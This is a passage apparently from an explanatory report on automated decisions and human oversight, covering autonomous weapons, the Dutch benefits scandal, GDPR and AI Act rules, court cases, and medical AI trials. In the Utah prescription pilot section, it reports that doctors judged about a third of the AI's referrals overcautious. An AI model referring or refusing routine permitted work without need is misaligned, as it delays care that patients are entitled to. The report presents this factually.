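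How much a state loses by complying depends on the rule. A ban on automatic missile defence would leave cities exposed, and hardly any government would accept it. States would give up less under a ban on unpredictable weapons, because no commander wants a weapon that may attack his own troops. A ban on targeting people would probably be the hardest to comply with. An army whose drones must turn back when they lose contact with their operators would be at a real disadvantage against one whose drones keep hunting soldiers.

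### Verifying autonomy

Autonomy is harder to inspect than most things a weapons treaty has restricted. Inspectors can count mines, but a software update can make a remotely controlled drone fully autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone flies under jamming, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted.

His own example suggests that investigators can sometimes learn more than this. Forensic analysis of the Russian drone found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Wreckage can show that a weapon was able to operate alone, although it may not show why it attacked a particular object. The records that the Senate bill would require could show this for a ground-based battery or a drone that returns, but not for a drone that destroys itself, unless it transmitted its record first.

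The mine treaty has no permanent inspectorate either. Its members report on their stockpiles each year, can question one another and can send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation. States can therefore agree on binding rules without reliable verification, but they depend more on trust, and countries that expect to fight each other have little of it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could at least regulate some things that outsiders can observe, such as where a state deploys its weapons and whether it keeps civilians out of the area.

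If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters of a treaty could leave the convention's talks and negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a mine ban did. According to the Red Cross, 163 states backed a call for negotiations when it came before a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out of such a treaty, as they did with the mine ban.

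## European law on automated decisions

The European Union already has binding rules for many automated civilian decisions, though governments may never agree on such rules for autonomous weapons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts which decisions organisations may leave to a computer. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those who make or use AI in sensitive areas. Together they are the fullest attempt so far to govern automated decisions through rules, disclosure and human review.

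### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score, based partly on whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

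A check could ruin a family because the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused payment plans to those it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The cabinet resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021, and the government has recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

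Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. Officials demanded repayment by letter without saying which document was missing, and some parents who requested their files received blacked-out pages. The official handling the case could not have explained the risk score. Going to court rarely helped, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

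The model was only one cause. People wrote the repayment rule, and officials found many of the victims by investigating childcare agencies, without using the model. Under a milder rule, a wrong flag would have meant only some paperwork for a family. But the model did direct suspicion towards foreigners, and the people who checked its results did not correct this. No single family could have discovered the pattern from its own file. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

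### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as an example the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter conditions.

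An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers a loan refusal made by a bank's software, but if the software recommends refusal and an employee agrees, the bank can argue that a human decided and that the article does not apply. European regulators tried to limit this argument in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It is hard for an outsider to check whether a review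 meets this standard.

The word "solely" also gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer who spends only a few seconds on each case, because that is the cheapest way to escape the restriction. The Dutch authority had officials check the flagged claims, so it could have argued that it never made a solely automated decision.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that it was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

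SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It called the factors and their weights a trade secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The state of Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order more disclosure. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

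The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The score therefore counted as a decision, even though the company that produced it was not the one that refused the loan.

The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, could say that it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally lacked the information to explain the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

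An agency whose scores play this role therefore needs one of the exceptions. The case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one, according to the law firm Michalsons. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that consumers can check, though the judgment may not be the only reason.

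The ruling is useful beyond credit because the Court considered how people use a machine's output. The best evidence of rubber-stamping is that the approver almost never departs from the recommendation, and the Court relied on roughly that evidence. But it set no threshold for how often the approver must follow the recommendation. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers probably draws strongly on the score, whereas one that refuses 60 may not. An approver can also have good reason to follow nearly every recommendation if the system is very accurate.

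The judgment leaves a gap in protection when people properly weigh automated advice before deciding. If the bank's staff often overrule the score, the agency may fall outside Article 22, and OQ may lose her right to learn how the score was produced. She would still be harmed if a wrong score swayed the staff against her.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a mobile phone company that refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to pay. When she asked for the reasons, the information she received suggested her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and withheld further details as a trade secret.

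An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided the company had already complied. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that produced each value. He also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own so she could check the answer. The court asked the EU judges how much of this she was entitled to.

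The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain these concisely and in a way she can understand, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

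Suppose an applicant scores 580 and the lender requires 600. The agency could tell her that she would have scored 610 without an unpaid bill from last March. If she had paid that bill, she would know what to dispute. Like the cardholder whose bank blocked his payment, she still could not detect a bias against her whole district. The explanation could also mislead her if the agency chose the change that embarrassed it least and left out others that mattered as much.

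The Court also ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides what she may see. The same applies to data about other people. Austria therefore could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. This arrangement is sensible because CK needs reasons she can use, and an official with the formula can check whether those reasons are true.

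However, the answer came more than five years after CK won a final judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. After such a delay, an explanation does little to help someone who needs a phone.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. It also includes systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, a description that fits the Dutch model. The second covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

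Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A benefits office could then learn, before using the system, that it is less accurate for self-employed parents.

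Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

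Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the system's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. In most of the listed uses, it must tell people that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

Finally, Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The article also applies to decisions that are not solely automated, so it covers many that Article 22 leaves out. It does not cover AI in products such as medical devices, or AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

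These duties would have helped in the Dutch case by giving officials information about what the scores meant and allowing parents to learn that a model had flagged them. They also come close to what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs.

Neither article specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case or how many cases she may handle in a day. The Act requires that she be able to stay aware of automation bias, but she may still give in to it. Awareness also would not have given the Patriot crews more time to decide.

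### The delay and the proposal to change Article 22

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The core obligations for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional agreement on the postponement on 7 May and a European Parliament vote on 16 June. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the law's adoption to 29 June.

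| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit, recruitment and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in the chapter that contains them. People may therefore not be able to use Article 86 before December 2027 either.

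Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite it. The current text starts from a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, while the new text would list when organisations may make them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies would know more clearly what they may do. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

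The proposal has lost support. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a parliamentary draft from June that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions.

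On 21 October, member states agreed their joint position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists changes to the rules on research, cookies and breach reports but none to Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the governments left the article largely alone. Parliament must agree its own position before it can begin negotiations with the governments, as The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

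### Defence is left out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law governs the conduct of war. A system loses the exemption if someone also uses it for a civilian purpose. For example, a police force that used an army's targeting program to assess suspects would have to follow the Act.

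The exclusion does not cover a company that defends its own network, because that is a civilian use. But the company's defensive software will usually still avoid the high-risk duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as an electricity supply, and its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

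| System | High-risk duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery | No | Exclusively military |
| Software that suggests targets to an army | No | Exclusively military |
| Software that isolates hacked computers at a power company | Probably not | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| AI safety component that controls pressure in a gas network | Yes | Critical infrastructure |
| Police software that assesses the reliability of evidence | Yes | Law enforcement |
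| Model that flags benefit claims for investigation | Yes | Essential public benefits |

The GDPR also allows for fast automated defence. Isolating an infected server is not a decision about a person, though automatically locking a customer out of her account might be. However, the preamble lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which national law may authorise automated decisions.

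With these gaps, Europe avoids a rule that would be unworkable against fast attacks, such as a duty to confirm each missile interception. But the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how much time is available. It covers both a battery with 60 seconds to fire and a system that helps an officer choose among buildings that will still be there next week. The officer has time for the kind of oversight that Articles 13 and 14 describe, but the Act does not require it. A national parliament could apply those articles to slow military decisions and exempt the fast ones.

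The exclusion also means that the Act will provide no direct evidence about human oversight in defence against attacks, even if it works well for loans and benefits.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rule took effect in February 2026. It generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation has a lawful reason to use the data and provides safeguards.

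| Question | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| May an organisation automate a significant decision? | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Yes, on almost any lawful basis |
| May it use sensitive data to do so? | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |
| When is a decision solely automated? | The regulation gives no definition; regulators and courts require real involvement | When no human is meaningfully involved |
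| What can the person do? | Obtain human intervention, comment and contest | The same, and the organisation must tell her about the decision |

The British statute does require human involvement to be "meaningful", and ministers can issue regulations about what qualifies. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but do not have to follow them.

Britain in effect relies on correcting automated decisions afterwards, whereas the EU restricts them beforehand. Whether correction is enough depends on how many people complain. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications, 300 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused contests the decision and wins, 30 get their loan and 270 don't. A reviewer who checked every refusal beforehand and caught half the errors would correct 150, but at ten minutes per application the work would take almost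 1,700 hours.

The British approach may be a fair trade-off for loans, since a refused applicant can try another lender. It is riskier for benefits, because a family without money for rent can't wait for an appeal, and people with the least time and education may be the least likely to bring one.

### Fines, cases and audits

The AI Act's high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet, so the evidence comes mostly from the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist. The fines came years after the harm, were paid by one part of the state to another, and were tiny compared with the billions that the Netherlands has set aside for compensation.

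Regulators can enforce the right to an explanation when someone complains, as they did in some later cases like CK's. In 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a customer with a good income and good credit. Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for a similar failure.

Courts have also examined whether claimed human review was real. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. A lower court had accepted Uber's account two years earlier, and the disagreement illustrates how hard the word "solely" is to apply.

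The public can sometimes stop a whole system in court. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The state had refused to publish the risk model, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid being flagged. The court held that without more transparency nobody could verify whether the intrusion into private life was justified. Campaign groups and a trade union led the case, and it did not depend on any individual discovering their score.

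Auditors have found faults without first receiving a complaint. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The auditors chose this small sample rather than drawing it at random, but six failures so soon after the childcare scandal suggest that rules alone did not make agencies comply.

There is less evidence that individual disclosure helps people contest decisions. Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited insurance customers in five European countries to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums, and found shortcomings and omissions in the replies. They did not test whether better replies would have changed any premiums. A regulator could test whether disclosure helps by comparing how often people contest decisions, and how often they win, when they receive a specific reason and when they receive a standard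 letter.

In the childcare scandal, the pattern emerged when people other than the parents compared cases. A lawyer noticed that many of her clients had the same problem, the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking for documents. An explanation for each parent would have given these people better material, but their work would still have been necessary.

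### Cost and empty compliance

Critics say that Europe's rules cost a lot and mostly produce paperwork. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would need €6,000–7,000 of compliance work and another €3,000–7,500 for verification, a total of about 5–9% of the system's value. A large bank can afford this more easily than a small software company, which may keep its product out of Europe. Delay also does harm if the product would have made fewer mistakes than the staff it was meant to help.

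The Commission estimated that human oversight costs a deployer €5,000–8,000 a year. If an hour of staff time costs €40, that pays for 125–200 hours, or 45–72 seconds per decision if there are 10,000 decisions a year. That budget may be enough if the reviewer examines only the doubtful cases, but not if she must reconsider every one. A deployer that budgets on this basis could have a trained overseer, a stop button and a full set of logs, and the overseer could still approve decisions without properly reviewing them, as Green warned.

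Some critics blame the regulators more than the text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that data protection authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read new exemptions just as narrowly. It says the Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments to its digital laws, should also have reformed enforcement. If that is right, looser wording alone would not lower costs much. But the Dutch tax authority had too little supervision, and both CK and OQ had to go to court because an authority had failed to get them an answer.

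Defenders of the rules can reply that weak rules also have costs, even if these don't appear in a company's accounts. The Netherlands is paying billions because an agency could act on suspicion without giving reasons. The rules also create evidence. Regulators need logs to examine, and courts need to know how often a reviewer disagreed with the machine before they can assess her independence.

The reply is convincing for records and audits but less so for mandatory human review, because the law does not require the evidence Green wanted. Regulators could ask a deployer how many cases each reviewer handles, how often she changes the outcome, and how many planted errors she finds. If she finds hardly any, the deployer should have to give her fewer cases, improve the information she sees, or stop presenting her approval as a safeguard. Similarly, an explanation of why the software reached its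 answer may not help a reviewer notice that the answer is wrong. Researchers have studied both human review and explanations most thoroughly in medicine.

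## Medical diagnosis: AI as adviser and AI as decider

American medicine uses AI both as an adviser and as a decider. A doctor can consult software that suggests a diagnosis, while some clinics use a camera whose software makes the diagnosis itself. Doctors can often find out later who had the disease, so researchers can count the errors made by the doctor, by the software and by the two together.

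### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to see when the agency expects to regulate their software.

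Exempt software must meet four conditions. It may not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

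The last condition in effect favours software that is transparent to its operator. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is a trade secret.

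Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking and blood pressure may therefore escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The principle is still sensible, because if the doctor can't check the software, someone else should do so before she uses it.

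Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor may find one confident answer harder to question than a list of three.

A larger weakness of the exemption is that developers must enable doctors to review a recommendation, but generally don't have to show that doctors who review it catch the software's mistakes. The agency says only that some developers may need to test usability.

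### A camera that makes the diagnosis

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find it early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months.

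Because the FDA could not rely on a doctor to catch errors, it needed evidence about the software itself. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial, and the clinics' own staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took more detailed images, which an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results.

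The trial had complete results for 819 people. The software detected 87.2% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Both figures beat the targets set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company, so it matters that the company had no control over the targets or the graders once the trial began.

About 24% of the participants had retinopathy serious enough for a referral. In a group of 1,000 similar people, the software would miss about 31 of the 240 who needed a referral and wrongly refer about 71 of the 760 who did not. A wrong referral means an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the next test is a year away, so there is often a second chance to catch it. The decision does well on the criteria of time and reversibility, so it is a good candidate for delegation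 even though it is not urgent.

Many patients never see a specialist, which is the reason to delegate diagnosis to AI. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or a referral for an ordinary examination. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred. A system that misses 13% of cases may therefore find more disease than a more accurate examiner whom most patients don't visit.

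The company accepts liability for harm caused by the software's diagnosis when a clinic uses it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for using the software correctly and acting on the result. This arrangement follows the position of the American Medical Association, which has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' misdiagnoses. It also addresses much of Matthias's worry about a responsibility gap, because the software doesn't learn while in use and its maker has agreed in advance to take responsibility for a measured error rate.

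### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic that lets AI decide whether to renew a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

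The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system compares the label with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI issued the renewal.

The system gains authority in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it has been sent. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be stricter, but the agreement specifies 250 patients. The agreement also lists what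 Doctronic must measure, but not how well the system must perform before it moves to the next phase.

After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The table converts these percentages into numbers of requests.

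| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Disagreed | 6 |
| Referred to a doctor | Justified | 19 |
| Referred to a doctor | Overcautious | 9 |

The six disagreements matter most, because in the last phase most such renewals would go to patients without a doctor checking them. They may not have been dangerous. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate at most. By then, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits either.

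These results come from a small sample that Doctronic's own doctors judged, and the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors were reviewing the AI's recommendations, so automation bias may have inflated the agreement rate. The sample is also too small to detect rare serious errors. If none of the first 250 patients suffers one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If none of 1,250 patients does, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or 2,400 serious errors in a million renewals.

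The retinopathy system had to pass its trial before clinics could use it, whereas Utah is collecting its evidence during use. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the pilot suspended and complained in April that it learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, which is a fair defence of the first phase but not of the later ones.

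The pilot also depends on regulators choosing not to act. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. The agency's guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, so Doctronic could hardly claim the exemption for software that advises doctors.

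Patients who are harmed can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard. However, a renewal carries a prescriber's name, and the state agrees not to discipline prescribers merely for lending their names. This arrangement works if everyone understands that the company is responsible, but a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label might reasonably think a doctor had considered her case.

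Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one for exercise plans, one for acne and a second renewal service. The acne system, from Nolla Health, can write a first prescription, but only for eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state has dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. The board's choice of physician and the outside evaluators both address the problem of a company's own doctors reviewing its work.

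### When people and AI do better together

The exemption for advisory software assumes that a doctor and a program together will do better than the program alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the best starting point for testing this. The survey, which Wilson and colleagues relied on, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, many of them outside medicine.

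For each result, they calculated a standardised difference, roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation

A positive g means that the combination beat both the people and the AI. The average was −0.23, so combinations typically did somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with people alone, the average was +0.64, so AI advice usually helped people, but often not enough to match the AI.

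Combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.46 where people were better at the task than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

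Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. If they mean that patients would be worse off, the inference is too strong, because the meta-analysis compares the human-AI team with whichever partner does better alone. A doctor with an excellent program may do better than a doctor with a mediocre one and still do worse than the excellent program alone. The inference does support the narrower point that an organisation has to repeat its comparison when the model improves.

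Combining also did worse on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, than on creating something, such as a text or an image, though only about a tenth of the results involved creation. Results varied widely between experiments, so a hospital can't know from the average what to expect from a particular program.

### Trials with doctors

Newer trials have tested large language models on diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4, designed for collaboration, that compared its diagnoses with the clinician's and explained where they differed. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

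| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The scores aren't comparable between rows because they come from different cases and marking schemes. But the AI alone scored highest in every row, and doctors gained much more in the two trials that gave them training or a purpose-built tool. This supports Sterz and colleagues' argument that better design can improve oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight improves on the AI alone. In the Pakistani trial, doctors using the AI did better than the AI alone in only 31% of cases.

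Another trial, on choosing treatments, had a different result. Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians how to manage cases that involved trade-offs between risks, costs and patients' wishes. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also took two minutes longer per case, which would be a problem in an emergency but not in an ordinary clinic.

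The scores for AI alone probably overstate its ability, because a doctor had already examined each patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. Bean and colleagues (2026) showed how much this preparation matters by giving 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios to act out. Language models given the full scenarios identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the same scenarios with those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion in the reply.

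Studies using written cases also can't measure whether patients get healthier. The Swedish MASAI trial, which covered more than 100,000 women having breast screening, comes closer. In the ordinary procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

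The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The result showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

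MASAI let the AI decide how much human attention each mammogram got, but left the diagnosis to radiologists. This may be a better use of their time than having them approve every output. A study of X-rays by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) also supports this kind of design. It found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of the radiologists' own information. Unless radiologists corrected these errors, it was usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

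Regular help from AI may also weaken a reviewer's skill, as the World Economic Forum warned. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

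### When the advice is wrong

An average score can hide the effect of an AI's mistakes. In a second Pakistani trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians trained to use AI six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. One group saw accurate advice throughout. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically, but this did not prevent the problem. However, the trial had no group without AI, and the first group had correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the difference comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad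 advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure with and without AI advice. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

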